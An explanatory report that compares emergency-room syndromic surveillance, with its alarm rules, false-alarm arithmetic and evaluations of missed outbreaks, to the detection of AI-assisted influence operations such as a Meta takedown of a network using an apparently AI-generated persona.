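# Lessons from Disease Surveillance for Detecting AI-Driven Influence Operations

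## What disease surveillance and influence-operation detection try to do

Syndromic surveillance means monitoring a population for signs of illness before diagnoses are confirmed. Health departments count emergency-room complaints, calls to nurse lines and sales of over-the-counter medicine, and look for unusual rises. An influence operation is an organized, deceptive attempt to shape opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Social media companies, governments and outside researchers look for these operations, which now often rely on artificial intelligence (AI) for their text, pictures and fake identities. Both groups try to find rare events in a large volume of ordinary activity, using weak evidence, early enough to act. Health departments have spent more than two decades measuring how often their searches fail, and several researchers and officials have proposed that people who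 fight online manipulation should learn from health departments.

### A rise in diarrhea after a blackout

On August 14, 2003, New York City lost power. In the days that followed, more people than expected came to the city's emergency departments with diarrhea. The city's health department could see the rise because many of those emergency departments were already sending it records of patients' complaints. The counts didn't show the cause, so health department staff telephoned patients with diarrhea and a comparison group who had come in with other complaints, and asked both groups what they had eaten since the power failed (Marx, Rodriguez and colleagues, *Investigation of Diarrheal Illness Detected Through Syndromic Surveillance After a Massive Blackout*).

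Among patients over 13, the odds of having eaten seafood were 4.8 times as high in the diarrhea group as in the comparison group, and the odds of having eaten meat were 2.7 times as high. Younger children showed no such difference. The investigators concluded that the illness in adults was associated with eating meat and seafood, which may have spoiled without refrigeration. This conclusion is uncertain because only 287 of the 759 people selected ended up in the study, and the plausible range for the seafood figure ran from 1.6 to 14.1. The surveillance system's role was to show that there was a problem to investigate, and the interviews then linked the illness to food.

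Surveillance systems sometimes raise an alarm when there is no outbreak. According to a news account on the site OODA Loop, a computer at the same health department detected a rise in patients at one hospital that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring at random. Nobody at the hospital had noticed it. City workers feared a new respiratory disease from Asia, so they questioned doctors, nurses and patients, and planned to isolate the patients if necessary. The rise turned out to be a coincidence, a cluster of unrelated conditions such as kidney stones and asthma. A department that runs a thousand such checks should expect about one alarm like this by chance.

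The US National Syndromic Surveillance Program collects data from emergency departments across the country. According to *About NSSP*, a description of the program by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), hospitals remove identifying details from each visit record and send the complaint, diagnosis codes, patient characteristics and location to a state or local health department or a regional data exchange. These pass the data to a shared platform called BioSense, where public health staff analyze them. About 85% of US emergency departments take part, often sending records within 24 hours. Britain runs a comparable service with more than 140 indicators, according to the 2026 review *Syndromic surveillance systems to detect outbreaks of gastroenteritis in high-income countries*.

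This differs from older disease reporting in the kind of data it uses. *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, by Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues, which the CDC published in 2004, gives an example from laboratory testing. A confirmed test result belongs to traditional reporting, while a rise in the number of tests doctors order is an indicator that appears sooner but is weaker evidence. Under the framework, a statistical deviation can justify an investigation but cannot by itself define an outbreak. Health officials make that decision, weighing how severe and contagious the condition is and what they could do about it.

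### A network called Ani, and others

In influence-operation detection, the closest equivalent to the blackout study is a takedown report, in which a company publicly describes a network it removed or banned. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) includes a typical case. Meta removed 25 Facebook accounts, 13 Facebook Pages and 13 Instagram accounts that targeted Armenia's parliamentary elections of June 2026. The network promoted the "Strong Armenia" party and the Russian-Armenian billionaire Samvel Karapetyan to voters in Armenia and to Armenians living in Germany, France and the United States. One Instagram profile presented "Ani", a 25-year-old of Berlin and Yerevan who promised honest opinions about Armenia. Meta judges that Ani was probably an AI-generated persona. The operators also ran their own media brand and shared genuine news articles that suited them. About 9,600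 accounts followed at least one of the Pages, and about 10,400 followed at least one of the Instagram accounts.

Meta attributes the network to ANO Dialog, an organization that the Moscow city government founded in 2019. An attribution is a judgment about who runs or pays for an operation, and the summary of the Armenian case does not include the evidence for this one. Meta also does not say when the network began or when Meta's staff first noticed it, so an outsider can learn the network's size and targets but not how long it ran before anyone caught it.

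Meta calls what Ani's operators did coordinated inauthentic behavior, or CIB, in which networks of accounts work together under false identities to mislead people. The company says it acts on the deception and coordination regardless of the message or whether the operators are foreign or domestic. It removes each network as a whole, because piecemeal removal would make it easier for the operators to come back. Meta reports that it has taken down more than 200 networks since 2017, a count that also includes networks engaged in espionage and organized harassment.

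The boundaries of coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) are unclear. In *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, Gleicher (2020), writing as Facebook's head of security policy, described routine action against deceptive behavior that fell short of CIB and acknowledged gray areas between acceptable and deceptive behavior. Health departments face a similar problem when they decide whether a cluster of cases counts as an outbreak, though they can often send a sample to a laboratory.

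AI makes the deceptive part easier. Every CIB network in Meta's 2026 report used generative AI in some form, from profile photos to automated production of text, images and video. One Russian network gave its invented people matching photos, videos, biographies and research articles. A commercial operation in Israel, with 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 on Instagram, used AI to write comments that fitted the posts they appeared under, to make its main accounts look popular. Such work once required many people, and some operators exposed themselves by posting the same sentence over and over. Varied text removes that clue. Investigators can still use behavior and technical traces, such as timing, shared infrastructure and links between accounts. Meta maintains that these remain effective, but its evidence comes from the networks it caught, which doesn't show how many it missed. Meta had not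 yet seen operators make extensive use of AI agents that plan and adapt by themselves, which would turn such a network into an AI swarm.

### The terms of measurement

Epidemiologists have a settled vocabulary for how well a detection system works, and most of it transfers to fake accounts without strain.

| Term | Meaning | For outbreaks | For influence operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A notice that a monitored count or pattern has crossed a set threshold; a reason to look, not a finding | The cluster that proved to be kidney stones and asthma | A burst of new accounts sharing the same links |
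| Baseline | The level or pattern expected when nothing unusual is happening | Usual diarrhea visits for an August weekend | Usual volume and timing of posts before an election |
| Sensitivity | The share of real events that a system catches | Outbreaks caught, out of all that occurred | Operations caught, out of all that ran |
| Specificity | The share of harmless cases that a system correctly leaves alone | Ordinary days without an alarm | Genuine accounts left alone |
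| Precision | The share of alarms or removals that are correct; epidemiologists call it positive predictive value | Alarms that lead to a real outbreak | Removed accounts that really were fake |
| Base rate | How common the thing sought is among everything examined | Outbreak days per year | Operation accounts per million |
| Timeliness | The time between the start of an event and its detection | Days from first exposure to alarm | Weeks or months from first post to discovery |

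Timeliness is harder to define than the table suggests. Buehler and colleagues measure it from exposure to when officials intervene, with milestones in between, including when the patient falls ill, acts on the symptoms, and enters a database, when an algorithm raises an alarm, and when a person decides to investigate. A fast algorithm helps little if the records arrive a week late. For an influence operation, the corresponding period would start when the accounts are created, a date the platform has but outsiders usually don't.

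Sensitivity is the hardest to measure because it requires counting what the system missed. The framework suggests comparing two independent sources, a technique biologists use to count animals. Suppose emergency-room data reveal 20 outbreaks in a year, telephone reports from doctors reveal 30, and 10 appear on both lists. The telephone reports caught half of the emergency-room outbreaks. If they also caught half of all outbreaks, there were about 60, of which the two sources together found 40 and missed 20.

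One could try the same with a platform's list of operations and an outside laboratory's, but the lists would have to be independent. They rarely are, because companies and researchers share leads. Meta credits the Slovak think tank GLOBSEC with first exposing a fictitious polling institute that one of the removed networks used in Moldova. Shared leads increase the overlap between the lists, which makes both searchers look more thorough than they are.

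### Why a good detector is mostly wrong

The arithmetic of rare events does more than anything else to limit both fields. Take a platform with 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to an influence operation, so that the base rate is 1 in 10,000. A detector has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, which sounds excellent. It flags 900 of the 1,000 operation accounts. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,000 innocent ones, which is 9,999 accounts. Of the 10,899 accounts flagged, 900 are guilty, and precision is about 8%. In general,

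precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)).

Small changes in the inputs have very unequal effects:

| Operation accounts among 10 million | Sensitivity | Specificity | Operation accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 99.9% | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.9% | 1,000 | 9,999 | 9% |
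| 1,000 | 90% | 99.99% | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 99.999% | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 38 | 90% | 99.9% | 34 | 10,000 | 0.3% |

Catching every operation account barely raises precision, but cutting the error rate on innocent accounts from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 raises it from 8% to 47%. The last row uses the size of the Armenian network, 25 Facebook and 13 Instagram accounts. At that size, the same detector would flag about 300 innocent accounts for every operation account.

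Medical researchers have long known that a test's precision falls as the disease gets rarer, while its sensitivity and specificity stay more or less fixed (*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*). For example, *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* estimated that where 1% of people had Covid-19 antibodies, about 80% of the positive results from several commercial tests would be false. Bioterrorism is far rarer than that, and Buehler and colleagues accept that a system watching for an attack will have near-zero precision as long as an attack is extremely unlikely.

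Health departments accept such figures because an alarm only starts an inquiry. Suppose an investigator examines all 10,899 flagged accounts in the first example, is as accurate as the detector, and makes mistakes unrelated to the detector's. The review confirms 810 of the 900 operation accounts and wrongly confirms about 10 innocent ones, which raises precision to nearly 99%. But this takes almost 11,000 reviews, and the two steps together miss 190 operation accounts.

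The assumption that the software and the investigator make unrelated mistakes is weak. Volunteers for a real campaign who post the same slogan from the same office on the same evening may look coordinated to both. Reviewing false alarms can also make people complacent, and Buehler and colleagues want evaluators to ask whether this has led a department to ignore a true alarm.

### Earlier proposals to borrow from epidemiology

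Daniel Gordon, a cyber-intelligence analyst at the US Defense Department, made an early and explicit case for treating influence operations like epidemics. In *Defending the Indefensible*, an essay on the national security site War on the Rocks, Gordon (2018) argued that the usual models of cyberattack fit influence operations badly because these operations exploit people rather than software, and people then pass the material on as they would a virus. He proposed adopting four of the CDC's strategies for emerging epidemics: educate the public, train the people who respond, use science to understand transmission, and find out where resources are short. For influence operations, this meant lessons in "information hygiene", training for journalists, and more money for fact-checkers and for the State Department's Global Engagement Center.

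The proposal in Gordon's essay to identify and share the precursors of an operation "just as with symptoms of disease" comes close to syndromic surveillance. Gordon suggested that the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in effect announce the themes in advance, but set no baseline or threshold and did not consider how often such a warning would be wrong. Gordon conceded that a comparison with Ebola or HIV misstates the danger, and that journalists are not quite medical personnel.

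The Covid-19 pandemic brought the idea into medicine under the name "infodemic", meaning an overabundance of true and false information during an epidemic. In 2021, David Scales, Jack Gorman and Kathleen Hall Jamieson proposed in the *New England Journal of Medicine* to treat misinformation with real-time surveillance, accurate diagnosis and rapid response. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Treating the Covid-19 ‘Infodemic’ as an Epidemic* summarizes their plan. They wanted monitoring sensitive enough to react before a claim went viral, a classification of false claims as diagnosis, and trained "infodemiologists" to answer them. They also wanted companies such as Facebook to give researchers de-identified data, and compared the lack of it to a near-total blackout of data from the center of an epidemic. Scales linked the plan to syndromic surveillance with the example that a rise in doctors'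 searches for the flu drug Tamiflu would point to an outbreak before official figures did.

CDC staff had by then begun to build such a system. Chiou, Voegeli and colleagues (2022), in *The Future of Infodemic Surveillance as Public Health Surveillance*, describe a report, issued every two weeks from February 2021, that sorted public worries and rumors about vaccines by risk and by whether they were growing. The report marked conspiracy theories about the drug ivermectin as a high and rising risk more than a month before the CDC warned of a rise in harm from its misuse. This is a single success, chosen by the staff who ran the system. They acknowledged that the work took a great deal of labor and subjective judgment, and that case definitions were unsettled. The work also raised the question of whether health authorities should be "arbiters of truth", which they thought serious but not insurmountable.

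A later review, *Understanding Interventions to Address Infodemics Through Epidemiological, Socioecological, and Environmental Health Models* (John, Gorman and Scales, 2025), was less favorable. It examined 379 measures against misinformation and observed that the epidemic comparison often dominates discussion of the subject although nobody has rigorously evaluated its assumptions. It also found that the criteria for deciding which claims were dangerous enough to answer were often vague. The criticism carries some weight because Scales had co-written the 2021 proposal.

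Most of these proposals borrow a theory of contagion that treats ideas as pathogens and believers as infected, so someone has to decide which ideas are diseases. A more modest approach would borrow only the methods of surveillance: establishing a baseline, investigating alarms, and keeping a record of misses and false alarms. Investigators would then look for networks of people hiding who they are, which they can identify without judging whether the networks' posts are true.

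### Two differences

Even this limited borrowing from disease surveillance has a problem, because influence operators can change their plans in response to published findings, while bacteria adapt only by evolving. Meta publishes the technical traces of the networks it removes so that other defenders can use them, but anyone can read them, including the operators. The Russian operation Doppelganger, which Meta has tracked since 2022, stopped its activity on Meta's platforms for more than a month from late January 2026, then returned in March with a new target, Hungary, which was about to vote. Its operators meanwhile started several smaller campaigns with different tactics, which Meta attributes to years of pressure. Another network, run from France and Spain, avoided the rules on political advertising by building an audience with harmless patriotic ads and then adding political content to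 its unpaid posts. A baseline drawn from last year's operations may therefore describe behavior that operators have already learned to avoid. The contrast with disease is not absolute, since an attacker with a biological weapon could also study how health departments watch for one.

The other difference is that detecting influence operations can lead to restrictions on protected speech. Health data raise legal problems too, and Buehler and colleagues thought it unclear whether officials could demand records on people with no sign of a reportable disease. But a patient whom a health department wrongly suspects of carrying an infection loses some time and perhaps some privacy, while an account holder whom a platform wrongly takes for a fake may lose the means to speak, possibly in the last weeks of a campaign. Wallace (2026) reported in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s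 automating more anyway* that in the fall of 2026 Meta's platforms restricted a Senate candidate in Florida, the American protest coalition No Kings and the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Each time Meta blamed errors in its systems.

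## Emergency-room surveillance: how alarms are set and how often they are right

Emergency-room surveillance starts with the few words a registration clerk or triage nurse types when a patient arrives. Thomas, Yoon and colleagues (2018) interviewed staff at six American health departments for *Evaluation of Syndromic Surveillance Systems* and reported that some hospitals record the complaint in the patient's own words, others have staff paraphrase it or choose from a menu, and some text fields cut off mid-sentence.

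Software then sorts each complaint into a syndrome, a broad group of symptoms. New York City's program began in November 2001 with four syndromes (vomiting, diarrhea, fever and respiratory illness) and put everything else under "other", as Balter, Weiss and colleagues describe in *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*. The CDC's BioSense platform searches the text for keywords, abbreviations and misspellings, and can count one visit toward more than one syndrome.

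Each day the software counts the patients in each syndrome category. New York did this for the whole city, by hospital, and by patients' home ZIP codes, since a rise too small to notice in the city's total may stand out in one neighborhood. The software then compares each count with a baseline.

### From a daily count to an alarm

Before 2001, most methods for finding unusual counts needed at least five years of records. After the anthrax letters of that fall, health departments wanted something they could start using at once. The CDC's Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) offered three rules that need only a week or so of data, which Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues (2005) compared in *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data*:

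- C1 takes the mean and the standard deviation (a measure of how much the counts vary) of the previous seven days. It raises an alarm when today's count is more than three standard deviations above the mean.
- C2 works the same way but skips the two most recent days, so its baseline runs from nine days ago to three days ago.
- C3 uses C2's baseline and adds up the excess over three days. For today and each of the two days before, the software works out how many standard deviations the count lay above its baseline, subtracts one, and treats a negative result as zero. It raises an alarm when the three results add up to more than 2.

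With x for a day's count, μ for the baseline mean and s for the standard deviation, the rules are:

C1 and C2: alarm if x > μ + 3s

C3: alarm if the sum of max(0, (x − μ)/s − 1) over three days > 2

Suppose a hospital sees 10, 12, 9, 11, 13, 10 and 12 patients with diarrhea on seven successive days. The mean is 11 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the alarm threshold for the eighth day is 11 + 3 × 1.41, or 15.2. It would take at least 16 patients that day to raise an alarm.

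In an outbreak that begins slowly, 14 patients might arrive on day 8, 15 on day 9 and 16 on day 10. In the table, C2 and C3 keep a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1.41 throughout, because we assume that daily counts before the first week were similar to that week's.

| Day | Patients | C1 threshold | C2 threshold | C3 sum (alarm above 2) | Rules that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
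| 8 | 14 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 1.1 | None |
| 9 | 15 | 16.7 | 15.2 | 2.9 | C3 |
| 10 | 16 | 18.5 | 15.2 | 5.5 | C2 and C3 |

C1 does not raise an alarm because each day's outbreak counts enter the next day's baseline and push the threshold up. The two-day gap in C2 delays this effect. C3 raises an alarm first because two moderately high days together are enough to trigger it.

These rules are easy to run and explain, but *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance* (Tokars, Burkom and colleagues, 2009) lists several weaknesses. The US military clinics in the paper's data saw 16% to 21% of the week's patients on each weekday and only 3% or 4% on each weekend day, so a rule that ignores the day of the week raises too many alarms on Mondays and Tuesdays. The rules also handle rare complaints badly. If nobody came in with a given syndrome all week, the standard deviation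 is zero, and software that substitutes a minimum of 0.2 will treat a single patient as five standard deviations above normal.

### What happens after an alarm

In New York, an analyst and a physician decided together whether to investigate an alarm and how far to go. For a citywide rise, staff first checked whether a few hospitals accounted for most of it. They then asked clinicians at those hospitals whether they had noticed anything unusual, and asked them to watch for similar patients. For a cluster in one neighborhood, staff read the list of patients' ages and complaints before calling the hospital. They also looked at other data, such as sales of over-the-counter medicine.

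If the rise still worried them, they asked hospitals for a log of patients seen since midnight. Eight hospitals could send this electronically. The others photocopied their paper logbooks, blacked out identifying details and faxed the pages, and health department staff coded the complaints by hand. For the most serious alarms, staff read medical charts and occasionally called patients or tried to collect samples.

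Getting samples was the hardest part, because most patients had gone home by the time an alarm appeared. On February 16 and 17, 2004, the city counted 1,803 patients with vomiting, against a predicted baseline of 1,487, and 942 with diarrhea, against 729. The department sent specimen kits for 20 children to five clinics and got back specimens from ten children. It sent five of these for virus testing, and four contained norovirus. The results arrived on March 24, more than five weeks after the alarm, when outbreaks in schools and restaurants had already suggested norovirus.

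### How many tests make many false alarms

A health department that watches 50 hospitals for 8 syndromes runs 400 tests a day. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the department will average four false alarms a day, or about 1,460 a year. If the tests are independent, fewer than 2% of days will pass without one.

The EARS rules have a false alarm rate above 1%. If counts followed a bell curve and the software knew their true mean and standard deviation, a harmless count would cross a threshold three standard deviations above the mean about once in 740 days. But seven days of data give a poor estimate of how much a count normally varies. In simulated data with no outbreaks, Hutwagner and colleagues found that C1 and C2 raised alarms on 2.8% of days and C3 on 4.8%. At 2.8%, the department with 400 tests would have about 11 false alarms a day.

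Systems that run more tests tend to produce more false alarms. England's national service analyzes more than 12,000 series of counts every day, according to *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service*. Michael Stoto, a statistician who had studied these systems at the research organization RAND, gave a hypothetical example in *Syndromic Surveillance*, a 2005 essay in Issues in Science and Technology. If each of about 3,000 American counties ran one test that gave a false alarm once in a thousand days, there would be an average of three false alarms a day across the country.

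A department can raise the threshold, which means missing more outbreaks, or wait for several days of data, which means finding them later. Wieland, Brownstein and colleagues (2007), in *Automated real time constant-specificity surveillance for disease outbreaks*, express the choice as an expected daily cost. With p for the probability of an outbreak on a given day,

expected cost = (cost of a caught outbreak × sensitivity × p) + (cost of a missed outbreak × (1 − sensitivity) × p) + (cost of a false alarm × (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)) + (cost of a quiet day × specificity × (1 − p)).

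Suppose an outbreak begins on one day in 1,000, and raising the alarm threshold increases specificity from 97% to 99% but lowers sensitivity from 60% to 40%. The department then avoids about seven false alarms a year and misses one extra outbreak every 14 years. The higher threshold is worthwhile if missing an outbreak, compared with catching it, does less harm than about 100 needless investigations. Few departments could fill in these numbers, since nobody knows how likely a bioterrorist attack is on a given day, but the formula shows which guesses a threshold depends on.

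### Testing with invented outbreaks

Mandl, Reis and Cassa, in *Measuring Outbreak-Detection Performance By Using Controlled Feature Set Simulations*, describe how to estimate sensitivity when real outbreaks are too rare to measure it directly. The tester adds invented patients to real daily counts from a hospital, runs the detection software, and records whether and when it raises an alarm. The tester then repeats the process with the invented outbreak starting a day later each time, so that the software is tested against the variation in every season. The invented outbreaks can be large or small, and sudden or gradual. A platform could test its fake-account detectors in the same way, by adding invented networks to real records of activity.

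Stoto used this method to show how much detection depends on an outbreak's speed and season. He added 18 cases to the daily counts of patients with flu-like illness at one hospital, which normally saw about three a day. In the "fast" version, 3, 6 and 9 extra patients came on three successive days. Outside the flu season, each of four detection methods had about a 50% chance of raising an alarm by the second day and almost 100% by the third. In the "slow" version, the 18 patients were spread over nine days, and the best methods had about a 20% chance by day 6 and 50% by day 9.

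During the flu season the results were far worse. The thresholds had to be higher to avoid alarms about flu itself, and the chance of catching the fast outbreak by the third day fell to between 3% and 19%. No method had a 10% chance of catching the slow one by day 9. A system that would catch an attack with flu-like symptoms in June could therefore miss the same attack in January.

Hutwagner and colleagues ran a much larger test, adding outbreaks of ten types to 56,000 sets of simulated counts. C1 caught 60% of the outbreaks, C2 71% and C3 82%. These results were as good as those of two methods that needed five years of records, one of which caught only 44%. But an outbreak counted as caught if the rule flagged any one of its days, so luck accounts for part of the score. A rule that raised alarms at random on 2.8% of days would catch about 18% of week-long outbreaks.

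C3's apparent lead also comes with more false alarms. Zhu, Wang and colleagues, in *Initial Evaluation of the Early Aberration Reporting System*, tested the rules on simulated data modeled on a hospital in Hillsborough County, Florida. When they set the thresholds so that C2 and C3 produced equal numbers of false alarms, C3 was no more sensitive than C2. They also found more false alarms when one day's count resembles the previous day's, which is normal for common complaints.

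Improving the baseline helped more than choosing among the three rules. Tokars and colleagues added patients to real counts from 340 hospital emergency departments and set the threshold so that every version of the rule raised alarms on 1% of days. Their starting version of C2 caught 40% of the additions. With a 28-day baseline, a higher minimum standard deviation and an adjustment for the hospital's total visits that day, it caught 65%. For the military clinics, the figure rose from 41% to 82%. Most of that gain came from the higher minimum standard deviation, and a separate baseline for weekends added less than three percentage points.

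### Error rates that change with the calendar

A surveillance system's error rate on a given day may differ from its average. Wieland and colleagues tested five standard statistical models on 12 years of emergency visits for respiratory complaints at a children's hospital, from August 1992 to July 2004. They fitted each model to the first six years and tested it on the last six. For almost every model, specificity changed with the day of the week, the month or the year.

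At an average specificity of 85%, or about one false alarm a week, four of the five models were most accurate in June and July and raised far more false alarms in winter. Those four set the alarm threshold by adding a fixed margin to the expected number of patients, which assumes that visits vary by the same amount all year. At this hospital, visits were both more numerous and more erratic in winter, so ordinary fluctuations crossed the threshold more often. The same models appeared to be better at catching outbreaks in winter, even though winter outbreaks are harder to see, because they were raising more alarms of every kind.

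The remedy was to predict the number of visits and its variation for each day, and to set the threshold from both. This kept specificity steady through the year. At 97% specificity, the method caught 58% of simulated outbreaks in which five extra patients came every day for a week, while the four models caught between 36% and 42%. The fifth model caught 68%, but at a specificity of 95%. That difference in specificity matters, because Wieland and colleagues calculate that moving from 90% to 95% can nearly double the precision of an alarm. However, the new method learned from six years of records, and EARS is meant for departments that don't have them.

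Political talk on social media is seasonal too. If the volume of posts is more erratic in the weeks before an election, a threshold that worked in a quiet month will produce a burst of false alarms when wrongly removing content does the most harm.

### What happened with real outbreaks

Balter and colleagues compared three years of New York's alarms with what else the health department knew. Between November 2001 and August 2004, the system raised 236 alarms for vomiting or diarrhea, 98 of them citywide and 138 for a single hospital or neighborhood. Of the citywide alarms, 73 came during the yearly waves of norovirus and rotavirus. The department linked only one other citywide rise to an outbreak, the one after the blackout of August 2003. It linked none of the 138 local alarms to an outbreak, but this finding is uncertain because the department had written records of only 20 of its 236 investigations,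 and short emergency-room charts rarely show what patients have in common.

The evidence on missed outbreaks is firmer. In the same period the department investigated 49 outbreaks of stomach illness it had learned of in other ways, each involving about ten people or more. Emergency-room surveillance detected none of them. In 36 of the outbreaks, few or no patients had gone to an emergency room. In two others, many of the patients were visitors who had left the city before they fell ill. In the remaining 11, patients did go to New York emergency rooms, but some of those hospitals weren't in the system and some patients arrived over days or weeks. In two cases, staff logged a whole group under a label such as "school incident", which the software couldn't match to any syndrome.

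One of these outbreaks, of norovirus at a grade school, made 150 children ill, and 65 went to the same emergency room. A doctor there reported it that day, but the hospital wasn't yet sending data. When Balter and colleagues later obtained its records and ran the usual analysis, they found a statistically significant cluster of six diarrhea patients where the baseline predicted 0.2. But a cluster that size ranked only 25th among the 138 local alarms, so staff probably would not have pursued it. The software had counted vomiting and diarrhea separately and grouped the children with adults. Analyzing age groups separately and combining the two symptoms would have produced a stronger alarm, but doing this every day would have added another 296 alarms a year.

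The EARS rules scored 40% to 82% on simulated outbreaks, while New York's system caught none of 49 real ones. The simulated results are probably better because every simulated patient appears in the data under the right syndrome. Mandl and colleagues acknowledge that their method skips the step at which software sorts complaints. In New York, most outbreaks were lost even earlier, because too few sick people went to an emergency room or clerks did not record their complaints usefully. A better alarm rule could not have found the 36 outbreaks that sent hardly anyone to an emergency room. Similarly, no analysis of public posts will find an influence operation that works through private messages.

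Stoto's essay describes a trial with better results. Four research teams searched 23 months of data from five metropolitan areas for 15 natural outbreaks that a separate group had identified and kept secret. With thresholds that produced a false alarm every two to six weeks, each team's best software caught all eight respiratory outbreaks, and the teams typically caught six of the seven gastrointestinal ones within one to three days. But the separate group had found these outbreaks in the data, so the trial shows only that software can quickly find outbreaks that are visible there. The New York comparison started from outbreaks that people had reported, whether or not they were visible in the data.

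Other systems report how often their alarms led to a confirmed outbreak or a response. *A cost-effectiveness analysis of three components of a syndromic surveillance system* reports 40 alarms over 15 months from clinics, schools and pharmacies in two provinces of rural China. Five were real outbreaks of chickenpox, influenza or mumps, and four of those came from a single primary school. In Austrian centers for asylum seekers, 26 of 405 signals, or 6.4%, led to an alert, according to *A Syndrome-Based Surveillance System for Infectious Diseases Among Asylum Seekers*. In England, about 0.8% of statistical alarms lead to public health action. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts confirmed outbreaks, the second alerts and the third official actions. An alarm can also be correct and lead to no action, since a real but mild rise may not need any. In all three cases,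 though, people dismissed most of the alarms.

### Different data catch different outbreaks

The English figure comes from Colón-González, Lake and colleagues (2018), in *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems*, who tested four data sources: emergency rooms, family doctors during office hours, family doctors outside office hours, and NHS 111, a telephone advice line. They simulated a flu pandemic and contamination of the water supply with cryptosporidium, a parasite that causes diarrhea. They then estimated how many of the sick would use each service and how many of those the service would record under the right symptom, and added those numbers to realistic baselines. This partly addresses the weakness of invented outbreaks, although the estimates rest partly on expert judgment. To limit false alarms, they counted an outbreak as detected only after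 three alarm days in a row.

| Source of data | Median days to detect a medium-sized flu pandemic | Chance of detecting a large water outbreak in a big city | Chance of detecting a small water outbreak in a mostly rural area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency rooms | 87 | 0% | 0% |
| Family doctors, office hours | 61 | 84% | 63% |
| Family doctors, other hours | 81 | 95% | 5% |
| Telephone advice line | 79 | 52% | 10% |

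All four sources detected every pandemic. Family doctors' office-hours records were the fastest, detecting a pandemic when about 12,600 people had symptoms. The emergency-room data did so only when about 111,000 people had symptoms, partly because only 7% of English emergency departments were sending data. With full coverage, detection time in the emergency-room data fell to 56 days, about the same as in the family doctors' records.

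Even if every emergency department had taken part, the emergency-room data would not have detected any of the water outbreaks, because people with diarrhea from cryptosporidium rarely go there. The best data source also varied by place. Out-of-hours doctors' records worked well in the city but badly in the rural area, where the system received only 7% of them. Increasing that share to 100% raised the chance of detecting the small rural outbreak from 5% to 93%.

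Waterborne outbreaks had to cause symptoms in 700 to 1,300 people for the best source to have an even chance of detecting them, and detection took 18 or 19 days. Colón-González and colleagues doubt that such a late alarm would be much use.

Each added source brings its own false alarms. Combining sources into one total reduces the number of tests but can hide a local event. Mandl and colleagues found this with two hospitals serving the same area. A model of the combined data was more sensitive to a simulated outbreak spread evenly across both hospitals, but separate models did better when the whole outbreak was at one hospital. They recommended running both kinds of model.

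### Early warning or tracking

The case for early warning goes back to a 1993 outbreak in Milwaukee, where a parasite in the water supply made more than 400,000 people ill. Investigators later found that sales of diarrhea medicine had more than tripled weeks before officials knew of the outbreak. New York set up surveillance partly because its water is unfiltered. But researchers found the rise in Milwaukee sales when they already knew what to look for. New York had no such outbreak in the years that Balter and colleagues studied, so they could not say whether the system would have caught one in time.

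Critics also point out that an alarm doesn't show which patients are part of an outbreak. Stoto's essay in Issues in Science and Technology gives the example of a hospital that expects 50 patients with flu-like illness and sees 55. Nobody can tell which five are the extra ones, so investigators have to look into all 55. Health departments often wait a day or two to see whether the rise continues, which sacrifices the speed the system was built to provide. Doctors would notice a very large attack without any software. Stoto suspected that the range between outbreaks too small to detect and those too large to miss might be narrow. He knew of no formal study of cost. New York put the annual cost of its system at $150,000, including routine follow-up, and the proposed federal budget for 2005 set aside more than $100 million for BioSense, not counting responses to alarms.

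People who run the systems mostly accept the criticism and defend the systems for other reasons. The six health departments that Thomas and colleagues interviewed in 2015 had each run surveillance for more than ten years. All six said it had not been routinely useful or efficient for detecting outbreaks early. Three could name one success, such as a foodborne outbreak that would probably have gone unnoticed, or a flu season that showed up several days before the usual reports. These departments were early adopters that chose to take part, so they were more likely than most to speak well of the method. That makes their verdict on early detection more convincing.

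The same departments valued the data for following events they already knew about. All six tracked emergency visits for opioid overdoses and marijuana, for which no other timely source existed. After the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, the city's system showed a rise in mental health visits, and officials arranged extra services. During a political convention in Denver in 2008, a sensor detected an organism that terrorists might use as a weapon. Officials checked emergency visits, found no increase in the relevant symptoms, and avoided a large decontamination effort.

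In Stoto's example of an anthrax attack, symptoms begin on average eight days after exposure, so quiet emergency rooms in the first week would offer little reassurance. Publicity can also distort the data. Only five people in the Washington area were known to have become ill with anthrax in 2001, but so many worried residents went to emergency rooms that surveillance systems there raised alarms.

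Emergency-room data are now routinely used to track common illnesses. *Evaluation Of The Connecticut Hospital Emergency Department Syndromic Surveillance System* reports that they are Connecticut's main source on norovirus, which doctors there aren't required to report. The same evaluation found that the counts tended to fall when bacterial gut infections rose, even when analysts looked only at bloody diarrhea, so the data are misleading for those infections, though useful for norovirus. In a more recent example from *Syndromic Surveillance* (2024), published by the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists, weekly reports showed the respiratory virus RSV peaking in mid-November 2022, before influenza and Covid-19.

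### What the CDC asks evaluators to report, and what they have found since 2020

The CDC's 2004 framework is voluntary for health departments. In it, Buehler and colleagues recommend that an evaluation describe the system, measure how well it detects outbreaks, report experience with it, and draw conclusions. The description should state what kinds and sizes of outbreak the system is meant to catch, and what sensitivity and specificity its designers want. It should also cover who supplies and uses the data, how software processes them, and the rules and trained staff for responding to an alarm. Ideally, evaluators would also compare the system with an alternative.

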